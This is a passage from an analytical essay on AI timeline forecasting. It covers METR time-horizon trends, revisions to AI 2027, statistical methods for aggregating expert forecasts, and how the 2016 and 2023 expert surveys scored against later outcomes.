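Here p is the system's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and a and b are chosen to fit the results. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. The calculation does not use the time the AI takes.

A system with a two-hour horizon can do some much longer tasks and fails at some shorter ones. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These figures imply that b is about 0.56 and that GPT-5 would complete about 26% of eight-hour tasks.

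The horizons have grown exponentially, and the growth has sped up. The method does not force this pattern, because the curves do not use the systems' release dates. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. According to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, it was about 3.6 months (110 days) by November 2026, and the best public models had reached horizons of 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

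The growth rate of time horizons is better established than the horizon of any one system. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. A consistent error in the human times could plausibly make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but this would not affect the doubling time. An error that grows with task length would affect the doubling time, for example if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best engineers. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

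AI performance is hardest to measure on long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, so they did little to distinguish the strongest systems from one another. Adding harder tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

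In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. METR soon estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast had been much too conservative. Yet the November figure of 27 hours is close to her original median. The comparison is rough because METR had changed the tasks by then, but the trend appears to have been a better guide than one noisy new measurement.

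### From 27 hours to a month of work

A person who works full time puts in about 167 hours a month. If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the time until it reaches 167 hours is

doubling time × log₂(167 / 27) = doubling time × 2.63

At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, this gives about 9.5 months from November 2026, or early September 2027. At the older estimate of seven months, it gives about 18 months, or around the start of June 2028. METR's next few measurements will show which rate is more accurate.

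Other assumptions matter more as the target becomes more demanding. The table shows how much later the date would be if one of them changed. The second row assumes that the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is as wide as for GPT-5.

| Change to the calculation | Extra doublings | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling | Delay at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's horizon is really 2.3 times shorter | 1.2 | 4 months | 8 months |
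| The system must succeed 80% of the time, not 50% | 2.5 | 9 months | 17 months |
| The target is a year of work, not a month | 3.6 | 13 months | 25 months |

The calculation also assumes that every doubling takes equally long. Some forecasters expect each to be quicker than the last, because a system that can plan and correct its mistakes over a month may need little extra skill to do so over a year. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches 167 hours after 8.7 months instead of 9.5, which is hardly different. But ten doublings take 23 months instead of 36, and infinitely many take

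3.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 36 months

On this assumption, no task would be too long after three years. The two curves are hard to tell apart with existing data because they are so similar over the first few doublings.

Equal proportional increases in the horizon may not reflect equal gains in ability either. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes, but that difficulty rose steadily with length for longer tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, the way a degree Celsius always represents the same change in temperature. An exponential curve on METR's chart measures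 progress in human task times, so a forecaster needs a further argument to conclude that intelligence is growing exponentially.

### From test tasks to real work

If the horizon does reach 167 hours in September 2027, an AI system would complete about half of the month-long tasks in METR's collection. That would not mean that a company could replace half of its programmers, let alone that HLMI had arrived. METR's tasks come from programming and AI research, and *How do you measure an AI boom?* (The Star, 2026) points out that the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can do.

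The main worry is that a program can mark most of these tasks. Developers can train AI on such work by trial and error, because every attempt gets a quick and reliable mark, so progress on it may be unusually fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

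METR's November update included some work of that kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how, earlier in the year, METR tried measuring ability in money. It gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already improved 33-fold. The two best models achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while human contributors spend roughly $2,500 for each 1%. Newer models may do better, but the result shows that systems with time horizons of many hours can still add little to a real research project.

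*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. The success rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. If the 50% horizon for this work is about three hours, a month of work is 5.8 doublings away instead of 2.6. That would take about 21 months at METR's current pace, and more than three years at the older one.

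In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses these figures to argue that METR's chart and AI 2027 badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than either had implied. The gap between forecast and practical ability is large enough to take seriously, but the evidence that progress is slower than forecast is less clear. In March the agents completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they did better than that on tasks twice as long. The task length they could manage at a 23% success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months.

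### An audit of the evidence

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Fabricio Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones from public records but audited the records instead, because he found that very few systems have the measurements a forecast needs. He collected what was public by 12 August 2026 about 62 AI systems, 27 of them closed and 35 with weights that anyone can download. He chose systems that were historically important or useful for linking compute to capability, so the sample does not represent all AI.

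To predict capability from compute, a modeller needs figures for both from the same systems. Costa found an estimate of training compute for 43 systems and a METR horizon for 26, but only seven had both. All of the downloadable systems had compute estimates, but none had a horizon. Most of the closed systems, including all the sample's 2026 releases, had no compute estimate. A modeller who fits a line through the seven systems with both is relying on companies' decisions about what to disclose.

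Costa also examined what happens when a benchmark changes. In January 2026 METR replaced version 1.0 of its time horizon with version 1.1, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. Costa compared the seven systems in his sample that had results on both. On a logarithmic scale, the new horizons rose 1.206 times as fast as the old ones (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). A doubling on the old version therefore corresponds to an increase of 2^1.206, or 2.3 times, on the new one. A trend that doubled every seven months on version 1.0 would double about every

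7 / 1.206 = 5.8 months

on version 1.1, with no change in the AI systems themselves. Forecasters who join old results to new ones without a correction would mistake part of this difference for faster progress. It can't explain the whole acceleration, since Greenblatt's doubling times for 2024 and 2025 were already getting shorter on the old version. But seven systems are too few to pin down the correction. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% difference between versions would take about 31.

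The evidence also depends heavily on METR, which produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit. A fault in its tasks or methods could affect nearly three-quarters of the results at once. Costa asks forecasters to name the version of each benchmark, explain how they joined it to earlier ones, and test their method on past data. He does not conclude that forecasting AI is impossible.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

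In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. In it, AI takes over all coding at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent, far better than people at everything, by the end of that year. The group supported the coding date with a model that projected METR's time horizon forward, with each doubling taking less time than the last, until it reached the level at which the group thought AI could replace the company's programmers.

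A commenter on tdo's thread soon pointed out that the authors' graph showed an 80% horizon of about four hours by the end of 2025, but GPT-5 managed only 25 minutes that August. The authors later admitted that the curve on the graph was wrong. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project calculates that the horizon had grown at 66% of the pace on the graph, but at 104% of the pace the authors' model implied for a scenario like AI 2027. The 104% figure includes a correction for METR's new version, so it depends on the kind of link between versions that Costa found hard to estimate.

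The same review graded the scenario's other predictions for 2025. A leading system scored 74.5% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year, against a prediction of 85%. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Overall, the authors judged that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 would become 32, and full automation of coding would arrive around the end of 2027. The authors did the grading themselves, and the overall figure depends on how they combined the results. A simple average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concern compute. By August 2026, the authors put the pace at 70–90%.

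Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) lengthened their forecasts during 2025, then shortened them in April 2026 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. New METR data explained part of the change, but Kokotajlo had also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that judgement alone moves the forecast about six months earlier, or somewhat less if doublings are getting quicker.

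In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that they did not know what time horizon would amount to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes

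5 × log₂(19 / 1) = 21 months

and gives May 2028. This method has a clearer finishing line but a less certain start. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about four times, while a METR experiment found between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR considered too low because keen users of AI were less willing to take part. Starting from 4 instead of 2 shortens the wait to 13 months, and starting from 1.2 lengthens it to 33.

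The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, after METR had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from using AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under their most aggressive model, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. They all now expect an AI that outperforms the best human researchers at AI research to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

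That conclusion relies heavily on one report. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, and that METR's measure covers work that is easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecast dates should move earlier, but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 a little below 50%.

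Modellers answer their critics by pointing out that an explicit model can be checked and corrected. AI 2027 deliberately includes many predictions that could fail. As a result, an outsider could spot the error in the graph, the forecasters could measure how far events lagged behind the scenario, and readers can see that the model gave a probability of under 4% to something the forecasters now believe has happened. A person's feeling that AI will transform the world "around 2030" offers nothing comparable to check.

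This is a good argument for writing models down, but it doesn't show that a corrected model will do better next time. One of the methods behind the November forecast keeps the old model and discards every simulated future in which AI speeds up progress by too little to match METR's estimate. The remaining futures were very unlikely under that model, which is a reason to doubt its structure as well as its settings. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault and reached no firm conclusion. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent groups routinely test influential models of this kind against outcomes, as happens in climate science and economics.

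### The same benchmarks and different dates

Two forecasters can agree on where benchmark scores are heading and still disagree by decades about HLMI. Epoch AI cites Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize. Lifland's median forecast for AGI was around 2031 when Epoch AI wrote, while Erdil has argued that AGI is several decades away. They differ crucially in how much they think benchmark progress indicates progress towards HLMI. Erdil can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think that they don't measure most of what human workers do.

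Success at predicting benchmarks can't settle this. If Lifland and Erdil both give an 80% chance to a certain score by next year, reaching it will support both theories equally and give neither forecaster a reason to move towards the other. The same problem arose in a survey of 421 people who forecast AI progress in 2025. Their median forecasts were close to the truth on several benchmarks, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says this would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030. But respondents who expected HLMI later than 2030 had predicted the year's events about equally well, so the results support their dates just as much.

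The two theories make different predictions about work outside the tests. If benchmark gains carry over to ordinary work, OpenAI's agents should soon complete most of its day-long research tasks, including those that require judgement. If they don't, time horizons on METR's tasks should keep rising while success on research tasks like these lags further behind.

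## How many forecasts are combined into one

Lifland and Erdil disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, and many respondents in a survey of thousands of researchers disagree just as widely. Reporting one date for the whole group requires a rule for combining, or aggregating, their answers. Reasonable rules can give very different dates, and the right choice depends on why the forecasters disagree.

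### Four results from three forecasts

Suppose three forecasters give a milestone chances of 2%, 30% and 60% of arriving by a certain date. The mean is (2 + 30 + 60) / 3, or 30.7%. The median, or middle answer, is 30%, and it would still be 30% if the lowest forecaster had said 0.01%.

Another rule uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability p has odds of p / (1 − p), so the three forecasts have odds of 0.0204, 0.4286 and 1.5. To find the geometric mean of n odds, one multiplies them together and takes the nth root:

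(0.0204 × 0.4286 × 1.5)^(1/3) = 0.236

Converting back to a probability gives 0.236 / 1.236, or 19.1%. This is well below the mean because 2% is extreme when expressed as odds. The odds for 30% are 21 times those for 2%, while the odds for 60% are only 3.5 times those for 30%.

Some forecasters then extremize the result, which means pushing it away from 50%. They raise the combined odds to a power a greater than 1, which changes a probability p to

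p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

With a = 2, the odds fall from 0.236 to 0.056 and the probability from 19.1% to 5.3%. The same three answers can therefore yield a forecast of about 31% or 5%, depending on how they are combined.

The choice between the mean and the geometric mean of odds depends largely on how far to trust extreme answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, compares a pair of forecasts of 1% and 10% with a pair of 0.1% and 10%. The mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, although one forecaster gives a probability ten times lower. The geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. This sensitivity is useful if the forecaster has good reasons for saying 0.1%, but a weakness if they are merely overconfident. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) notes that, with the geometric mean of odds, a single answer of 0% makes the combined forecast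 0%, provided nobody says 100%.

The mean also has a mathematical guarantee, which *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses to justify averaging. Its Brier score is never worse than the average score of the individual forecasters, because

score of the mean = average individual score − variance of the forecasts

If the milestone in the example doesn't arrive, the three forecasters' Brier scores average 0.150. Subtracting the variance of their forecasts, 0.056, gives the mean forecast's score, 0.094. One forecaster may still do better than the mean forecast, but nobody knows in advance which one. Unlike the mean, the geometric mean of odds isn't guaranteed to get a Brier score at least as good as the forecasters' average.

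In practice the difference between the mean and the median is often small. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) combined ten AI-generated forecasts per question and found that the mean and the median did about equally well, and both did much better than a single forecast. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) combined thirty forecasts at a time from a forecasting tournament and found that the median generally did better than the mean. Taking medians also helped in the XPT.

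### Shared and separate evidence

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out when each rule gives the correct probability. Averaging is correct when the forecasts describe rival possibilities, only one of which applies. The formula used earlier to allow for doubt about a theory is an average of this kind. Averaging is too cautious when forecasters have separate evidence about the same thing.

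*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example in which the right combined forecast depends on whether the experts have seen the same evidence. Two experts forecast whether a coin will land heads on its next toss. Before any tosses, every degree of bias is equally likely. Each expert has seen one toss land heads and so gives a probability of 2/3. If they saw the same toss, the combined forecast should also be 2/3. If they saw different tosses, the coin has landed heads twice and the combined forecast should be 3/4. This raises the odds from 2:1 to 3:1, which is the same as extremizing by raising the odds to a power of about 1.6.

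Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, argue that forecasters who know they lack some of the evidence sensibly stay closer to 50%. If many people with different information all say 60%, someone with all of their information could be much more confident. The paper's other reason applies only to the mean of the forecasts. If the best estimate is 99%, random error can raise a forecaster's answer by at most one percentage point but can lower it by many, so errors pull the mean towards 50%.

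In a tournament on world events, extremizing improved Brier scores even when applied to the median. But Baron and colleagues later found cases in which the best power was below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were too extreme. In the mathematical model in *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), a small push towards the extremes can do harm but is more likely to help. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* raises another concern, that the analyst has to choose the power. Analysts usually choose one that would have worked on past questions, but there are no such questions for HLMI.

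Pushing forecasts away from 50% can even move them in the wrong direction. Suppose that everyone starts with a 5% chance that a milestone will arrive this year, and that two forecasters then find separate, independent evidence that raises their estimates to 10%. Squaring the odds of 1/9 gives a combined forecast of 1.2%, which is lower than before either found any evidence. The formula in Tammet and colleagues takes account of the starting point:

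combined odds = 1/9 × 1/9 × 0.95/0.05 = 0.235

This gives 19%. A forecaster combining opinions about an unlikely milestone therefore needs to know what the others believed before they looked at the evidence, and surveys rarely include this question.

### How ESPAI turns three answers into a curve

Forecasts of dates are harder to combine because each respondent has a whole curve of probabilities. For ESPAI, Grace and colleagues choose the gamma curve that makes the squared differences between its probabilities and a person's three answers as small as possible, then average the heights of all the curves at each year t:

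F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

where Fᵢ(t) is the probability on person i's curve that the milestone will have arrived by year t. The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

The date when the combined curve reaches 50% need not match the median respondent's 50% date. If three researchers give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, 2040 and 2100, the median date is 2040. But if their probabilities for arrival by 2040 are 90%, 50% and 1%, the average is only 47%, so the combined curve reaches 50% after 2040. If the first researcher instead gave 70% for 2040, the average would fall to about 40% and the combined date would be later still, although nobody had changed their own 50% date.

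In the 2023 survey, the difference was reversed. When respondents named years for HLMI, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years, but the average curve reached 50% after 17. When they gave probabilities for fixed years, the median answer for 40 years ahead was 50%, but the average curve reached 50% after 34.

Averaging the years themselves would be much worse, because a few people give enormous numbers, and the mean answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years. The geometric mean of odds doesn't work either, since many respondents gave probabilities of 0% or 100%, and many fitted curves come extremely close to those values. Adamczewski therefore compared only the mean and median of the probabilities. The median curve starts below the mean curve and ends above it, because a minority who gave very early dates raises the mean at first and a minority who gave very late dates holds it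 down later.

Adamczewski found that respondents' probabilities of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 formed two large clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. The average falls between them and looks like moderate uncertainty, a view that hardly any respondents held.

The gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't always pass through all three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski used more flexible curves that matched every answer exactly, the combined forecast still hardly changed.

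Adamczewski made a much bigger change by giving the HLMI and FAOL questions equal weight in a single forecast. Using the median to combine responses, he gets a 20% chance that all tasks or occupations are automated by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He combined the questions because he thinks readers remember only one number and tend to choose the earlier one. Of seven articles he found that reported either result, six gave only HLMI. The combined date hides the effect of question wording, as does the published date of 2047, which mixes the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities versions. Adamczewski also recommends showing how much respondents disagree. For 2048, the middle half of their probabilities ran from 1% to 60%.

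### Giving some forecasters more weight

All these rules can give some people more influence than others. In the risk analyst Roger Cooke's method, experts first answer test questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, they give a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. An expert whose ranges miss the true value on five of ten questions is probably overconfident, since a calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 600 tries. The analyst gives more weight to experts who are well calibrated and whose ranges are narrow enough to be useful, and may give the others none.

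In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) cite evidence from forecasting tournaments suggesting that the skill of the people in a group may matter more than how their answers are combined. They also rank five kinds of evidence about a person's skill, roughly by how closely each is related to later accuracy. Past accuracy comes first, and expertise, such as qualifications and knowledge of the subject, comes last. But finding skilled people in this way took more than 100 questions that resolved within about nine months.

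An analyst could give more weight to HLMI forecasts from people who predicted benchmark results accurately. This avoids waiting for HLMI to arrive, but it assumes that skill at predicting benchmark results carries over to predicting HLMI.

### Letting forecasters see one another's answers

In a Delphi study, experts answer separately and anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own, usually over several rounds. The method doesn't require a known outcome, so it can be used for any milestone. But people may move towards the group's answer without learning anything. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites research showing that just seeing other people's predictions can make a group's predictions less diverse and its combined forecast less accurate.

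Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, observed something similar in AI systems. Teams of language models estimated quantities, then revised their answers after seeing their teammates'. Three rounds of debate made the answers 93% less spread out but left their shared error practically unchanged. Models that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's improved just as much. But discussion can help if it brings in something new. *AIA Forecaster* added a supervising AI that tried to resolve disagreements between the individual forecasts, and it did substantially better than the mean of those forecasts. These experiments used AI systems rather than people, but they show why agreement at the end of a Delphi study isn't evidence of accuracy.

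### Scoring people on predictions about their peers

Other methods are designed to find knowledge that a simple average would hide. Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed the "surprisingly popular" rule in 2017. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer, and the analyst picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose that 60% of a group think Sydney is the capital of Australia and 40% say Canberra. Those who say Canberra know that many people get it wrong, so they predict many votes for Sydney, while those who say Sydney expect nearly everyone to agree with them. If the average prediction for Canberra is 25%, its actual share of 40% is higher than predicted, so the rule correctly picks it.

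The rule doesn't require known outcomes, but it does require a minority that knows something and also knows that others don't. On a question about next year's benchmarks, that minority might be employees of AI companies who have seen unreleased models. On HLMI, a minority may expect to be outnumbered only because its view is unusual, and the rule would favor that view whether or not it was right.

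Intersubjective scoring evaluates forecasters by comparing them with their peers. In its simplest form, a person who gives probability p when the group's combined forecast is c receives a penalty of (p − c)², which the analyst can calculate without waiting for the outcome. In reciprocal scoring, a variant, forecasters in one group earn rewards for predicting the median answer of another group.

Scoring forecasters by how close they are to the group forecast can work better than waiting for the outcome, because a single outcome is partly luck. If an event has a 70% chance and fails to happen, a forecaster who said 70% gets a Brier score of 0.49 and one who said 30% gets 0.09, where lower is better, although the first was right about the odds. Scored against a group forecast of 65%, they get 0.0025 and 0.1225, which correctly ranks the first forecaster higher. In *Psychometric Measurement of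 Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds*, 894 people made forecasts and predicted what others would forecast, and scores based on peers measured their skill more efficiently than scores based on outcomes.

Peer-based scores can be calculated even if nothing resolves for decades, and researchers have begun to collect the necessary answers. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) asked 67 experts when computers capable of subjective experience will exist, and also what the other experts would say. But a peer-based score is reliable only if the group's forecast is. If the group gives HLMI by 2040 a 60% chance and the evidence justifies 20%, a forecaster who says 20% receives a penalty of 0.16 and one who copies the group receives none.

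### Why a thousand experts may be worth ten

Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that people share. Suppose that each of n forecasters has an error with variance s², and that the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of a sum is the sum of the n variances plus a covariance of rs² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. The mean is the sum divided by n, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by n²:

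(ns² + n(n − 1)rs²) / n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

If n forecasts each have a random error with variance s², and the errors of any two have correlation r, the variance of their average's error is s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. If r is zero, this is s²/n, and a large enough group has almost no random error. If r is positive, the variance never falls below rs². The group is worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters, which can't exceed 1/r. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question in 2023 would be worth about ten. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) calls such upper limits "remarkably low", and *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) notes that experts' opinions are typically highly correlated.

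A shared bias is worse still. If everyone's answer is on average b years too late, the mean is also b years too late, and its expected squared error is

b² + s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

Suppose that b is 10 years, s is 20 years and r is 0.2. A typical error is then about 22 years for one forecaster and 13 years for the mean of 1,714. Yet a 95% confidence interval based only on how much the answers varied would extend less than one year either side of the mean. The interval shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion of researchers like its respondents, not how close that opinion is to the truth. Grace and colleagues point out that their interval was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because they asked more people, not because people agreed more.

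Nobody can measure r or b for HLMI before the outcome is known. To measure shared error in language models, Fortuna and Bertalanič gave 15 of them 529 estimation questions with known answers. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so thirty answers were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. Thirty answers from different models would have been equivalent to about 1.65. Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced its error by 1.7%, compared with at least 74% if the answers had been independent and unbiased. People are probably more varied than copies of one model, but the result is a reason not to count many AI-generated forecasts as many opinions.

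Experts who rely on the same theory are likely to make the same errors. Suppose a hundred researchers all believe that larger versions of current systems will be enough for HLMI, and each answers 69% after allowing for doubt, as in the earlier example. If the theory is wrong, all of them are wrong about it, so their combined forecast should still be about 69%. Squaring the odds would raise it to 83%, but that would count one shared theory as separate evidence from different people.

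Popular theories also get more weight in a simple average, whatever their merits. If 80 researchers hold a theory that implies a 90% chance and 20 hold a rival theory that implies 20%, the mean of their forecasts is 76%. Someone who found the two theories equally plausible should say 55%. A theory's popularity is some evidence for it if its supporters examined it independently, but much less if they learned it from the same teachers and papers. If a survey recorded which theory each person relied on, readers could choose the weights themselves.

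### Uncertainty within experts and disagreement between them

The variation in a group's forecasts has two sources, since each person is unsure and people also disagree. If every forecaster gives a range of possible values, an analyst can separate the two:

total variance = average variance within forecasters + variance of forecasters' means

For example, half of a group might expect a benchmark score of 60 and the other half 80, with each forecaster's distribution having a standard deviation of 10 points. The average variance within forecasters is 100 and the variance between the two means is also 100, so each accounts for half of the total variance.

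LEAP's results are close to this. Across the questions that let forecasters express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total variation to uncertainty within forecasters and 51% to disagreement between them. Neither share includes errors common to all the experts, because these don't produce variation. With this split, a typical expert's own standard deviation is only about 70% of the whole group's, so someone who consults one expert will usually see too narrow a range of possibilities. For example, the median expert gives a 60% chance that AI will solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, but a quarter of the experts give more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%.

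A similar calculation can help show what people disagree about. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public about the American economy. Respondents gave their own probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, which avoids the wording problem in LEAP. They also forecast the economy under each scenario. A person's overall growth forecast should be the average of the growth they expect in each scenario, weighted by the probability they gave it. Two people's forecasts can therefore differ because they expect different progress or because they expect the same progress to have different effects.

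Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run economic outcomes mainly because they expected different effects from highly capable AI, and less because they disagreed about how quickly AI would improve. This contradicts Cunningham's 2025 argument, as Karger and colleagues describe it, that the pace of progress was the main source of disagreement. Views also differed more within each group than between groups. So even if all the experts agreed on when AI will reach a given capability, most of their disagreement about its long-run economic effects would remain.

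## How dated forecasts have turned out

Even carefully combined forecasts can only be judged against outcomes. Many forecasts of AI milestones made since 2016 have now reached their dates. Some milestones came earlier than forecast and others later, often within a single set of questions.

### The 2016 survey, scored in 2023

In the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in 2016, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when 32 narrow tasks would become feasible. The tasks ranged from folding laundry to winning the Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) checked the median answers six and a half years later. Because "feasible" meant that a leading laboratory could do the task within a year, Levermore allowed a year's delay and scored the forecasts as of 5.5 years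 after the survey.

Levermore judged that AI had publicly achieved ten of the 32 tasks, compared with about nine implied by the researchers' answers. The researchers' Brier score was 0.21. Levermore had only the years in which researchers gave each task a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, so he rounded probabilities down to the nearest of these levels. For example, he counted a task with a 10% chance after five years and a 50% chance after ten as a 10% forecast. AI had achieved six of the 24 tasks counted at 10%, three of the seven at 50%, and the only one at 90%, winning the World Series of Poker.

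Murphy's decomposition of these results gives

0.018 − 0.021 + 0.215 = 0.212

for miscalibration, discrimination and base-rate uncertainty. Someone who gave every task a 31% chance, the share that AI in fact achieved, would have scored 0.215, almost the same as the researchers. They were right about the overall pace but not much better than that at saying which tasks would come first. Levermore also shuffled the dates among the tasks at random and got a worse score of 0.31, which he took as a sign that the researchers knew which areas would move fastest. He shuffled only once, however, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27.

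Levermore worried that rounding down had penalised the researchers, but the rounding made little difference. Drawing straight lines between the three dates instead gives a score of 0.22. His judgements about what AI had achieved matter more. He first published a score of 0.19, then changed his mind about two tasks. The change for StarCraft had no effect, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens, so the whole increase came from deciding that AI could now explain its moves in games. The score would rise to 0.24 if he also counted writing a good high school essay as achieved, which an essay by Microsoft's Bing chatbot soon made reasonable. Levermore's 90% range for the number of tasks achieved was 7 to 15, and he could not count anything that laboratories had kept private.

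The researchers underestimated AI's progress in language and programming but overestimated it in several games and physical tasks. They gave AI an even chance of writing simple Python code within ten years and of answering open-ended factual questions well in the same period, and it did both sooner. They also gave it an even chance of playing Angry Birds better than any human within four years and of folding laundry as well as a shop employee within five and a half, but Levermore found that it could do neither.

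The survey's largest errors became clear only after it was scored in 2023. The researchers gave AI a 10% chance of matching the best Putnam entrants by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2051. That forecast looked excellent in 2023, but in late 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best human entrant had scored 90.

Scoring the tasks again would be a better test of the researchers' 50% estimates, because the estimated date for 15 of the 32 tasks was 2026, ten years after the survey. Levermore had already counted six of those 15 as achieved in 2023, so two more would bring the total to more than half.

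### Milestones from the 2023 survey

By the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues were asking about 39 tasks. Respondents gave all but six of them at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. The table compares some of these forecasts with what AI had done by December 2026.

| Task | Year of even chance, 2023 survey | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune an open-source language model without help | 2028 or earlier | Probably reached |
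| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | 2028 or earlier | Probably reached |
| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam | About 2035 or earlier | Reached |
| Solve a Millennium Prize Problem | After 2033 | Reached |
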